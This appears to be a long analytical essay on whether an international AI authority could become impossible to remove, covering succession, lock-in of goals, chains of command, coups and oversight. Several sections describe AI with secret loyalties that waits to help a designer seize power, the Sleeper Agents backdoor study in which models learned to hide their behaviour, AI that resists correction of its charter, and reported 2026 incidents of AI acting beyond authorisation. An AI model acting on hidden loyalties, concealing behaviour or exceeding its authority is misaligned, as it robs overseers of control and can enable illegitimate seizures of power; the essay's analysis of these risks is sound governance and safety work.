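AI could speed up medical research and so help rulers live longer. Some have already tried to extend their lives. According to 80,000 Hours, Kim Il-Sung took blood transfusions from young Koreans, and Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev spent millions of state dollars on research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition.

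Tullock's argument suggests that if a ruler no longer died of old age, his colleagues would have a stronger reason to kill him. A young heir is little threat to a ruler because he expects to inherit eventually. Without that prospect, he is as dangerous as an ambitious brother. The same is true of every minister who hoped for promotion. An ageless ruler would therefore also need protection from the people around him. If an accident killed him after three hundred years, nobody alive would have managed a succession before.

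A regime might instead screen its heirs. Caplan imagined brain scans that expose secret sceptics and genetic tests that keep independent-minded people out of the party. An earlier edition of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* adds that machine learning may improve lie detection, which could help a regime hire only true believers. AI systems could also review everything a candidate writes or says from childhood, which no secret police force has had the staff to do.

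Screening can reveal what candidates believe now, but people change once they hold power. Caplan concedes that perhaps nobody could have foreseen Khrushchev's break with Stalinism, and he says that Gorbachev's full intentions are still unclear. Even a perfect lie detector would not catch a candidate who sincerely expects to stay loyal and later changes his mind. Whoever runs the tests would also decide who can inherit power, so rivals would have another position to fight over.

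A ruler might also leave instructions for AI systems to follow after his death. 80,000 Hours describes an AI with full control of the army, surveillance and cybersecurity that keeps pursuing a dead dictator's goals. Such a ruler would have no impatient heir, and his supporters would have no reason to fight over who commands next. The arrangement depends on keeping the AI's goals constant, which is a separate technical problem.

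The arrangement also depends on nobody needing to reinterpret the instructions. An order to "protect the nation" would become unclear if half the population moved to another planet, or if the nation merged with its neighbour. If a living person may settle such questions, that person is the real successor, and the succession struggle returns as a fight over who gets to interpret the founder. The arrangement prevents this struggle only to the extent that it excludes human judgement, and if it does so entirely, even the founder's most loyal supporters cannot correct a disastrous mistake.

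Finally, an AI might itself be the ruler. It need not age, and it could make new decisions in situations that a dead ruler's instructions didn't cover. But an authority that wants the best AI in the world has to keep replacing its systems with better ones, and each replacement is a kind of succession, since the new system may pursue different goals. An authority with rivals couldn't avoid this for long, but one with no rivals left could stop upgrading, just as Caplan's world government could stagnate without falling behind.

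### Popes, parties and boards

The theory of succession crises assumes a single ruler whose rivals would kill to take the office. Most proposals for a global AI authority would put a board in charge, and boards have long had ways to replace their members.

The papacy shows that orderly succession can take time to learn. After Pope Clement IV died in 1268, the cardinals needed almost three years to choose his successor, who then ordered future electors to be locked in until they agreed. From 1378 to 1417, two and later three men claimed to be pope at once. But no serious rival pope has appeared since the middle of the fifteenth century, although popes are usually old when they take office and vacancies are frequent. The electors know who may vote and how many votes it takes to win, and they mostly have no armies to dispute the result with.

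Centuries of orderly succession haven't kept the Church's policies fixed. Popes appoint the cardinals who elect later popes, which should favour continuity. But when the cardinals elected the 76-year-old John XXIII in 1958, many observers expected him to be a caretaker, and he instead called the council that, among many other changes, let priests say Mass in local languages.

Political parties can also make succession orderly. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), under various names, held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. From 1934, each president served a single six-year term and in practice picked his successor. Ambitious politicians could wait their turn, and supporters knew the party would still be there to reward them. Kokkonen and Sundell cite earlier research suggesting that parties help autocracies survive partly because they provide succession rules.

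A party's rules last only as long as its leaders accept them. In 2012, Svolik cited China as an example of an authoritarian country with regular, institutionalised changes of leader. In 2018, China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency, and Xi Jinping has since begun a third term.

An international board with staggered terms would be even less vulnerable to a succession crisis. No member would inherit the whole authority when a colleague left, so there would be no crown prince. The remaining members could carry on while governments filled the empty seat. The premise that an irreversible authority has no succession crisis is therefore easy to satisfy without AI. AI matters more where one person rules, or where a board wants to ensure that new members won't change its policy.

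### Does regular rotation keep an authority removable?

A rule that every member must leave after a few years prevents any one person from holding power permanently, but it can still let a group keep it. In Mexico, replacing the president every six years helped the same party stay in office for seven decades. Voters finally ended the party's hold on the presidency in an election that it did not control, a power that the rotation of presidents had not given them.

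The effect of rotation depends largely on who chooses the new members. If sitting members choose their own replacements, they can pick people who agree with them, and the authority may last longer because loyal new leaders keep joining it. If governments choose the members, they can send critics. Even then, rotation may apply to only some of the seats that matter. Ten of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council serve two-year terms, but the other five are permanent, and no amendment to the UN Charter can take effect unless all five ratify it.

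Short terms also have a drawback. A board member who serves for two years will depend for information on staff and AI systems that have been there for twenty, so the staff and AI systems would keep most of the power even as the board changed. On the other hand, former members would know how the authority works and, unless it silenced them, could warn others if it was hiding its mistakes. Without such warnings, secrecy might stop outsiders from discovering that removal is warranted.

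Rotation can give outsiders power over an institution that can't work without new members. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, had seven members with four-year terms and needed three of them for each case. The United States refused to approve new appointments, and by December 2019 only one member was left. The body has been unable to hear appeals since, although it never agreed to stop and most WTO members wanted it to continue. Governments could disable an AI authority in the same way by leaving its seats empty, but only if its machines stopped without a board to instruct them.

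## How AI could keep an institution's goals unchanged

Machines that carried on without a board would need a goal that did not change. Human institutions rarely keep the same goal for long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Such an institution would have to store its goal without loss, build AI systems that understand the goal and reliably pursue it, and stop anyone or anything from disrupting the arrangement.

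### From a stored goal to a lasting institution

An institution's goal might be a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, or doing whatever some group of people would have wanted. Written records leave out most of what the institution's founders thought. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of genetic engineering. An AGI could spend years questioning founders about difficult cases and then keep everything it learned. If scientists learn to run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, later generations could even consult a copy of a founder.

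The institution would then need AI systems that pursue the stored goal. Getting AI to pursue the goals its builders intend is called the alignment problem, which Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge is unsolved. They think a dominant institution would face an easier version than today's companies do. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and because the institution could ban competing AI, its own systems could be slow and expensive. It could test thousands of copies in simulated crises, examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty, and often reset them to a version that had passed the tests. If people fail to solve alignment but keep building more capable AI, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling instead of humans.

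An institution with copies of everything it needs all over the world could recover from any local disaster. Global disasters are rare, and AI systems running on nuclear power could outlast the years of darkness after a large asteroid impact. People would also find it hard to bring the institution down. AI systems would run the power stations and factories as well as the army, so a general strike would achieve nothing. Rebels would have to attack, and the institution could in principle assign an AI system to watch every person on Earth. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that it would need to go so far, and think it might be enough to control very destructive weapons, unauthorised space travel and possibly the spread of some ideas. Among possible disruptions, they are least sure about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do damage everywhere if one institution ran everything.

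The argument depends on two large assumptions. The first is that someone develops AGI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, though the necessary safeguards might take years longer to develop. The second is that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, for instance because most of the world's powers agreed to create and arm it.

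Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid. They are less certain about alignment and loyalty, because they cannot show that they have thought of every way an AI system's goals might change. They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, since that would require no new technology. To last for trillions of years, it would have to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, and it might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. The larger figures hardly matter for people living under an authority, since even a thousand years would be far too long to wait.

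### Three copies of a charter, or seven

Storage is the easiest part. Suppose an authority keeps three copies of its charter in three cities, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted each year. At the end of each year, officials compare the copies and restore the majority version. They lose the original only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

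With seven copies, at least four would have to go wrong in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.00003%. Each extra pair of copies makes the risk roughly thirty times smaller.

| Copies | Chance of losing the charter in a year | In 1,000 years | In 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 3 | 0.03% | 26% | Almost certain |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.03% | 29% |
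| 11 | 0.00000004% | 0.00004% | 0.04% |

Computers can apply the same method to every digit they store. An estimate in the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, based on the error rate of ordinary computer memory, suggests that a petabyte of data (about a million gigabytes) would very probably survive a billion years. Engineers would have to store five copies of every digit at each of five sites, correct errors daily and replace worn-out hardware. Storing 25 copies would be a heavy burden for all of a civilisation's data, but a small one for a charter and the few AI systems that interpret it.

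The calculation depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose all seven copies run on the same software, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a fault in it corrupts all of them at once. The yearly risk rises from 0.00003% to about 0.1%, roughly three thousand times higher. Over a thousand years, the authority would have a 63% chance of losing its charter. It could lower the risk by using several kinds of software, but not by adding more copies that run on the same software.

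Majority voting also can't find a mistake that was in every copy from the beginning, because officials compare the copies with each other and not with what the founders meant. Voting among AI systems has the same limit. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently and taking the majority view, which would remove changes that are effectively random. But if all the systems came from one original model, they could share a blind spot and all be wrong, and error correction would then preserve the mistake along with the rest of the charter.

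### When learning changes what an AI system wants

A perfect copy of the charter is of little use if the goals of the AI systems that read it change. To enforce a ban on dangerous AI, the systems would have to keep learning about new chips, new methods and new ways of hiding a laboratory. If engineers could store an AI system's goals in a separate file that learning didn't change, they could preserve the goals by preserving the file. But human values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and new experiences can alter them. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the same might be true of AGI.

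One argument is that an institution could stay loyal to a goal even if individual AI systems did not. Five hundred years after its founding, for example, an authority might have to decide whether a new kind of computer falls under its ban. It could start several fresh copies of its original AI system, which would have had no time to change, and tell them only what they need to know. It could give each copy the facts in a different order to check whether the order, which should be irrelevant, affected the verdict. The fresh copies could also question the experienced systems and report any that had begun to doubt the charter.

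If the copies still could not agree, the authority could choose an option that was safe but not ideal, and keep its systems away from whatever had caused the disagreement. In the extreme case, the authority would stop all philosophy, and perhaps all technological progress, so that no new dilemmas arose.

A commenter in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* raised a harder problem. An AI system might discover an argument that seems to show a better way of achieving the original goal, but that is convincing only because of a flaw in how all the institution's systems reason. Every system would then pursue a different goal while believing that it was still loyal. The commenter doubted that anyone could design a filter to catch all such arguments. A co-author replied that an institution could give most AI systems narrow jobs, let a few work on engineering, and allow none to do anything resembling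 philosophy, though he thought this would be a bad idea. The commenter was not convinced that engineering and philosophy can be separated, because people often have to answer philosophical questions before they can use a new technology safely.

The commenter's objection seems right, because nobody has shown that a learning system can keep its goals for a million years without losing most of what makes learning useful. However, an authority whose goals drift is not necessarily easier to remove. If all its machines changed in the same way, they could keep enforcing its rule just as effectively for a purpose nobody had chosen. Drift would help the authority's subjects only if it divided the machines against each other or made them willing to give up power.

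### Old instructions in new circumstances

A charter can become as unclear as a dead ruler's orders, even if the AI systems that read it have stable goals. For example, it might forbid anyone to train an AI system using more than a certain amount of computation. Two centuries later, engineers might build dangerous AI without anything that resembles training. The charter's wording would permit this, although the founders would surely have wanted to stop it.

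In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how an institution's founders could use AGI to keep its goals unchanged. They would give an AGI the goal of enforcing their constitution and the power to do so, and store copies of it in several places. Later generations could reload the original and ask it whether the AI systems then in charge were still following the constitution. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, who helped write the American Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it.

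Madison and Hamilton defended the US Constitution together in *The Federalist*, but by 1791, only a few years later, they disagreed about whether it allowed Congress to create a national bank. Hamilton argued that it did, and Madison argued that it did not. A better record of the founders' views would not have settled the question. It is easier to preserve an institution's behaviour than its original purpose. An AI authority could settle such disputes by a fixed rule, such as always following the view of one stored system. This might give consistent answers for a very long time, even if they were not what most of the founders would have wanted.

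### A constitution without rivals or new inventions

Other states have often forced governments to change. Japan, for example, had almost given up guns but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time because the government would have no competing states and AI could help keep the constitution in place. One method it mentions is to save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing the workforce with fresh copies.

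They make this point briefly, in a long list of problems that rapid AI progress could bring, and say only that the constitution could last that long. But rivals also give a government a reason to keep its army, laboratories and backups in working order. An institution without rivals might stop checking whether its backups still worked, and its constitution would then survive only if nothing else ever put those backups to the test.

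New technology is another common cause of upheaval. Farming brought larger settlements and more hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Forethought argues that this kind of disruption would end at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have made every major invention. Progress would probably slow before then, as fewer discoveries remained. Finnveden and colleagues had made much the same argument in 2022.

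But an authority would have to survive until then. MacAskill expects advanced AI to produce a great many inventions in a few years or decades, so the upheaval could be worst while the authority was still new. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a new invention would be unlikely to unseat an institution that was already dominant and had as many loyal AI systems as it wanted. An AI authority might have a further advantage, because its mandate would already let it restrict the technology most likely to threaten it.

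In a footnote, Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that aims to keep power, do what its people want, and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology led people to want a different institution, the existing one would have to give up one of these aims. An authority that put its people's wishes first would then let itself be replaced, even if no rebel could have defeated it.

### Karnofsky's doubts

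Holden Karnofsky (2021) takes lock-in seriously but is much less sure of it. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls lock-in a weak point of his own series of essays, which argue that this century could matter more than any other because of AI, and says he is "far from confident" in his thinking about it. He believes that technology could remove many of the things that have kept societies changing, including death, generational change, natural disasters and rulers' limited knowledge of what is going on. But technology would not obviously end competition between societies, because even a government in complete control at home could be attacked from outside.

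A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* raised a similar doubt. If several immortal institutions with different values fought each other, natural selection might decide which survived, and the result could be as hard to predict as the evolution of life on Earth. Karnofsky thinks the competition might end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained a lead equivalent to several centuries of science, if the great powers agreed to divide up territory in space, or if defence became much easier than attack.

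Karnofsky's objection applies fully to a treaty inspectorate, but much less to a joint AGI project that has already overpowered everyone else. He therefore mostly doubts that such a project could come to exist, and his objection doesn't settle how long it would last if it did.

### Why feasible does not mean likely

Finnveden and colleagues mostly avoid saying how likely any of this is. They do not claim that the long-term future depends heavily on what people do now, because perhaps almost nobody would build a lasting institution whose goal they could not change later, or perhaps most people would come to want similar things after enough thought. They also do not claim that stability would require great effort. If people no longer aged, invented nothing new, and could easily make AI loyal to any goal, values might become stable without anyone planning it.

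They give some reasons for thinking that people might choose stability. If there is a fixed chance every year that a society enters a state it can't leave, it will almost certainly do so eventually. Karnofsky similarly observes that a society opposed to lock-in has many chances to change its mind, while a few years under leaders who favour it could settle the matter for good. Both arguments assume that a society could enter such a state and never leave, which is part of what critics dispute. The yearly chance might also fall over time if people learned to recognise attempts at lock-in and stop them.

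Forethought adds that rulers would not need a permanent system at the start. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then for forty. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If the rulers had a 90% chance of success at each stage, they would have about a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take a little over 10,000 years. To last indefinitely, they would have to keep making each stage less likely to fail than the one before, even as the stages grew longer. Better AI might let them do that, though small yearly risks of collapse could still add up.

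### Fixing a goal or fixing a way to change goals

A stable institution can still change its policies. Finnveden and colleagues write that AI could preserve democratic decision-making, among other things, and they think it could be good for an institution to resist all change except a few kinds that people endorse, such as change through voting or moral reflection.

AI that keeps its goals constant can make an authority easier to remove, depending on the goals it is given. Suppose two authorities have equally loyal AI systems. The first tells its systems to enforce a particular limit on AI forever. The second tells its systems to enforce whatever limit two thirds of the member states last approved, and to shut the authority down if two thirds vote for that. Both authorities have made an instruction permanent, and both could defeat a rebellion. But the member states can end the second authority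 with a two-thirds vote, and its board can't stop them because the AI systems would follow the vote.

However, the vote would have to be a real check on the authority. Forethought warns that future rulers may be able to design AI systems, and perhaps people, that approve of the regime. If the authority could shape what voters wanted, or create new voters, it could win every vote while still respecting the results.

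The founders would also have to decide whether the voting rule could be changed. If two thirds of the states could abolish it, one bad vote could put the authority beyond anyone's control. If nobody could change it, later generations would have to keep it even after they had found a better way to make decisions. One compromise is to let the states change the rule only through several votes held years apart, which would give opponents of a bad change time to organise.

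## Whose commands the authority's AI systems obey

AI systems that would shut down the authority if its member states voted to do so could, with different instructions, obey a single director just as reliably. The choice of instructions matters more with AI than with human staff, who sometimes refuse orders. Governments have fallen when soldiers refused to shoot. If AI did all the surveillance and enforcement, there would be no soldiers to appeal to, and people's chance of removing the authority would depend heavily on whom the AI obeyed.

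### Why rulers depend on people who can refuse

No ruler can personally guard a border or search a million homes. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals but still needed his guards to believe they should obey him.

The economist Ludwig von Mises went further and claimed that no dictator could defy public opinion for long. Caplan (2007), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, argues that this greatly overstates the power of revolution. Stalin, for example, kept power after forcing Soviet peasants onto collective farms that most of them hated. One more rebel hardly changes a revolt's chance of success (perhaps from 0.53278 to 0.53279, in Gordon Tullock's example) but risks injury or death. Even if people expected a revolt to succeed, they would put up with a great deal first if they also expected it to kill a tenth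 of them. On Tullock's view, there should be no revolutions while the army stays loyal and the ruler is willing to use it.

Much therefore depends on the army and police. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think this is mainly because nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, including friends and relatives of the security forces. Campaigns that won over some of those forces were much more likely to succeed, though soldiers may also desert a government because it is already losing.

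Resistance has become less successful since then. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and about 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. One likely reason is that campaigns had become smaller, averaging 1.3% of the population at their peak, compared with 2.7% in the 1990s. So governments were already getting better at surviving protest while they still depended on human soldiers.

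A single refusal also rarely stops a determined government. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers led the troops in. A government still needs thousands of other officers to obey, but AI might remove that need.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) extends the point from soldiers to workers. Throughout history, elites have needed other people to produce wealth and fight wars. If AI and robots did both, elites would have less reason to pay for public education or tolerate democracy. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast.

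### The Soviet coup of August 1991

On 19 August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to stop Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the secret police, so they formally commanded almost every armed unit in the country. They confined Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea, announced that he was ill, and sent tanks into Moscow. Tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, had called for a general strike.

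Several tank crews outside the parliament went over to Yeltsin. The commander of the air force opposed the coup, and the commander of the paratroopers kept in touch with both sides. Members of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, were unwilling to storm the building. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles on the second night, and the next morning the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow.

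The plotters were also hesitant and badly prepared. They failed to arrest Yeltsin on the first morning, when Alpha had men near his house, and accounts differ on whether anyone gave a final order to attack the parliament. Obedient machines can't make up for leaders who don't give orders, but the plotters probably hesitated partly because they weren't sure their troops would obey.

Suppose instead that every tank and special unit had been an AI system under one chain of command headed by the defence minister. There would have been no soldiers who could change sides or be persuaded by the crowd. The plotters could have arrested Yeltsin and cleared the building with a few instructions.

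Now suppose that the chain ended with the president. Gorbachev refused to approve the coup, so the machines would have ignored the plotters, and the coup might have failed within minutes. However, the vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, had declared himself acting president, saying that Gorbachev was ill. If the machines had accepted him as president, they would have obeyed the plotters. In 1991, thousands of people decided for themselves whether to believe Yanayev, but with automated forces the outcome would have depended on how one system checked who was president.

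### How a small group could gain control of the machines

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a few people seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that openly obeys him. Someone who helps build the AI could make it secretly loyal to them, so that it works normally until it has a chance to help them take over. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into other people's computers. An international monopoly on frontier AI would create this third danger by design, because one organization would have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

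A hidden loyalty in an AI system could defeat any formal rule about who commands it. The charter might give command to the member states, and the AI might obey them for ten years while it waited for instructions from one of its designers. If that AI helped build the next generation of systems, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of behaviour would be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023, but to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and one method taught some models to hide it better. The experiment shows that a hidden rule planted on purpose can survive safety training, but not that anyone has created a loyalty complex enough for a coup.

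Inspectors are more likely to find an AI system's hidden loyalties if they can examine more than its answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. Member states checking for hidden loyalties would therefore need the kind of access that the authority had the strongest security reasons to refuse.

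AI developers have begun to write rules against their models helping with a coup. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 forbids them to help any group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic itself asks. It compares the AI to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and explains that seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many people. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life.

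These rules could restore some of the protection that human refusal used to give. A well-trained system might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. But if all the machines are copies of one model, they will probably all refuse or all obey, and whoever trains the model decides which. Developers can also change their rules or make exceptions. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A global authority would probably use specialised systems.

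### Five possible chains of command

Who could dissolve the authority would depend on the chain of command its AI systems follow. The table covers only the case where the AI faithfully obeys whoever its designers chose.

| The AI obeys | Who could dissolve the authority in practice |
|---|---|
| The director | The director |
| The governing board | As many board members as the rules require |
| A charter that the AI interprets | Anyone the charter names, if the AI agrees that its conditions hold |
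| The law as courts read it | A court with jurisdiction, or whoever can change the law |
| The member states jointly | As many states as the voting rule requires |

Under a director or a board, no outside group could end the authority without its consent, so it would not be removable.

**The director.** A director with sole command of the AI systems could act quickly in an emergency, but the board would have no practical way to dismiss a director whom the systems still obeyed. In the similar case of a private company that builds AGI, Forethought expects a de facto autocracy if the AGI obeys the chief executive. The director would also be an obvious target for kidnappers, blackmailers and thieves, since anyone who controls the director controls the systems.

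A governing board makes it harder for one person to take over, though Forethought warns that a company's chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or start ignoring it once AGI existed. An international board could have the same problem if it learned about the AI only from the director.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. If AI had done the employees' work and obeyed the board, the dismissal would probably have stood. If the AI had obeyed Altman, the board couldn't have removed him even with every employee's support. Automation can strengthen a board against its director, but it also removes employees as a check on the board.

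**A charter that the AI interprets.** If the AI systems obeyed a charter that they interpreted themselves, no official could order them to break it. That would be valuable if the board became corrupt, but the AI would also decide what the charter meant. For example, a clause might let the states dissolve the authority "when the danger from advanced AI has passed", and the AI might never agree that it had.

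The designers would also have to choose how far the AI should defend the charter against change. A corrigible AI system accepts correction and shutdown by those entitled to order it, so if the wrong people gained that right, they could make it abandon the charter. An AI that resisted all changes would be safe from them, but it would also resist people trying to fix an honest mistake. The charter could name an outside group with the right to dissolve the authority at any time, for any reason. This would leave the AI little to interpret, but it would in effect put that group in command.

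**The law as courts read it.** In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, serve their superiors only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and argue that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to abuse and tyranny.

Earlier proposals often required programmers to translate a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI can already read and reason about laws written in ordinary language with some reliability. Future AI agents could look up changes in the law and consult lawyers in difficult cases.

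The proposal matters most for governments because courts often struggle to punish them after they break the law. Officials may have immunity, the state may pay their damages, or a president may pardon them. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that an AI that simply carries out its superior's wishes would lack personal morality and a human official's fear of prison and disgrace. International bodies can be even harder to sue than governments. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, victims sued the UN in New York, but an appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016.

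Law-following AI could make an authority removable without anyone having to defeat it. If the board ignored a valid vote to dissolve the authority and a court upheld the vote, further enforcement would be illegal, so the authority's AI systems would stop working for the board.

But the AI systems would need a way to identify which court to obey. National courts might contradict one another, and the International Court of Justice can settle a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. The workshop report discusses an approach for urgent cases, in which AI could act on its best prediction of what a court would decide. In August 1991, such an AI would have had to predict whether a court would accept Yanayev as acting president while Yeltsin was declaring the coup illegal.

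Tyranny can also be legal. If the authority could write its own laws or appoint its own judges, law-following AI would enforce whatever the authority wanted. Strict obedience can also make reasonable laws oppressive, because legislators often expect officials to overlook minor breaches. O'Keefe and colleagues note that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. They also ask whether law-following AI should follow a law's exact wording or its purpose, and any answer would give the AI's designers some of a judge's power.

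If the AI systems obeyed **the member states jointly**, the states could end the authority against its leaders' wishes. The authority would also be hard to capture, because several governments would share control of its AI systems. Forethought argues that if one member of a joint project became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

The states would have to agree on how to count votes. One vote per country would give Iceland the same weight as India. Votes in proportion to population would be fairer, but Forethought points out that advanced technology could allow very rapid population growth, including growth in the number of digital people. The country that grew fastest could then take over. Forethought prefers to fix each country's share at the start, though it admits the shares could later become badly out of proportion.

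The AI systems would also have to recognise who speaks for each state. In 2021, rival governments claimed Myanmar's and Afghanistan's seats at the United Nations. The General Assembly postponed a decision, so envoys of the governments that had lost power at home kept the seats. An AI authority could face the same kind of dispute over a state whose vote would decide whether the authority survived. Splitting command among several keyholders would make votes harder to fake, but somebody would still have to decide who holds each country's key.

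### What happens when overseers can't judge the AI

Courts or member states can use their power sensibly only if they know what the authority is doing. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that political theory has always assumed that rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar minds. He considers an AI system that is far more capable than any human institution and has a limited public task, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. Humans may suspend or dissolve it, and must renew its mandate from time to time. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so his argument doesn't depend on the AI being hostile.

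He divides accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions. Overseers need to see what an institution does, make it justify its decisions, and impose consequences if it does badly. Central banks usually face all three. They publish minutes and answer questions from legislators, whose staff economists can check whether inflation is on target. If the bank's leaders do badly, politicians can replace them. Politicians can still question and replace the leaders of a bank that explains itself poorly, so a weakness in one check need not undermine the others.

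Rost argues that all three checks would weaken together if the AI were far more capable than its overseers. The overseers might not understand its records or be able to judge whether its justifications were sound. They would not know when to punish it, and the AI might avoid the punishment anyway. Suppose, as an illustration, that each check has a 20% chance of missing a serious abuse. If the checks are independent, all three miss it less than 1% of the time. If they all depend on the same skill, and overseers lack that skill in 20% of cases, all three miss it 20% of the time.

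Overseers might instead judge the AI by its results, as people judge a central bank by inflation. But Rost observes that the AI could change the conditions that affect those results, and might understand the measurements better than the people using them. Under a worldwide ban, the overseers would also have no unregulated country to compare the results with.

Rost contrasts this with the Roman dictator, an official with full power to deal with an emergency for up to six months. Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days, and resigned. Rost says such arrangements worked because the dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans, belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and would face consequences if he refused. These conditions no longer held once generals had armies personally loyal to them. Sulla became dictator without a time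 limit in 82 BC, after his soldiers had captured Rome. He eventually resigned, although nobody could have forced him to.

The argument is convincing about transparency and answerability, but less so about sanctions. A legislature can cut off an institution's funding without understanding its work, and an authority's mandate can expire automatically unless the states renew it. Making such decisions in ignorance is unwise, but possible. Rost himself considers sanctions the easiest of the three checks to preserve. But states that couldn't judge the danger for themselves might be too frightened to impose sanctions.

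His argument also applies less to an inspectorate with human staff and modest AI, because outside experts could probably assess the inspectorate much as they assess a central bank. An authority run by humans but dependent on superintelligence would be harder to assess, since even its own board might not be able to judge what its AI was doing.

### Overseers with AI of their own

Rost considers only a single superintelligent system, and accepts that several systems checking one another would change his analysis. Member states might therefore recover some independent judgement by using their own AI. This AI wouldn't have to be as capable as the authority's, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, a student can follow a proof that she couldn't have discovered.

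If the authority closed a data centre and claimed that engineers there were about to train a forbidden system, the states' AI could compare the authority's evidence with electricity records, chip deliveries and the engineers' own files. If the evidence didn't support the claim, the states could demand an explanation. The states would need access to the original records, since even excellent AI can't find a lie in a summary that leaves out everything relevant.

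The states would also need AI that didn't come from the authority. A system supplied by its laboratory could contain a hidden loyalty or share the blind spots of the system it was checking. But if states built their own, they might need to work close to the limit that the authority exists to enforce. They could instead develop narrower systems for auditing, which would be less likely to turn into the dangerous AI they had banned.

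Human overseers might not be able to judge their own AI either, but it would still help them to have two systems that different people had built in different ways. If the systems disagreed, the overseers would know that at least one was wrong and could look more closely. Agreement would be less informative, because both could be wrong in the same way.

Capable AI could therefore help overseers see what the authority was doing and test its explanations, but it wouldn't by itself let them stop the authority. If the enforcement systems obeyed only the director, the member states might have proof of abuse and still be unable to act on it.

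### AI that exceeds its orders

In 2026, leading AI developers reported that some of their systems had acted beyond what people had authorised. For now, these incidents weaken the premise that an authority would have no disobedient staff, because its AI systems might not obey the rightful commander, whoever that is. They don't establish that an authority's AI would refuse to shut down, and developers may learn to prevent such incidents.

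Disobedient AI would not necessarily help the authority's subjects. The soldiers who hesitated in 1991 could see the crowd and imagine their own families in it, whereas an AI system might disobey because of a training flaw unrelated to anyone's welfare. It could ignore a court's order to stop as well as an order to attack protesters. Member states that wanted to be sure of ending the authority would need a way to disable its AI systems that did not depend on their obedience, such as control over their electricity.

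## Whether states could regain the balance of power

States that couldn't trust an authority's machines to obey them would have to rely on their own strength. Many international relations theorists would expect this to work. They think that when one state threatens to dominate the rest, the others fear for their independence and resist by forming alliances, building up their own forces, or copying whatever made the leader strong. If they are right, a global AI authority that became too powerful would provoke rivals that could resist it.

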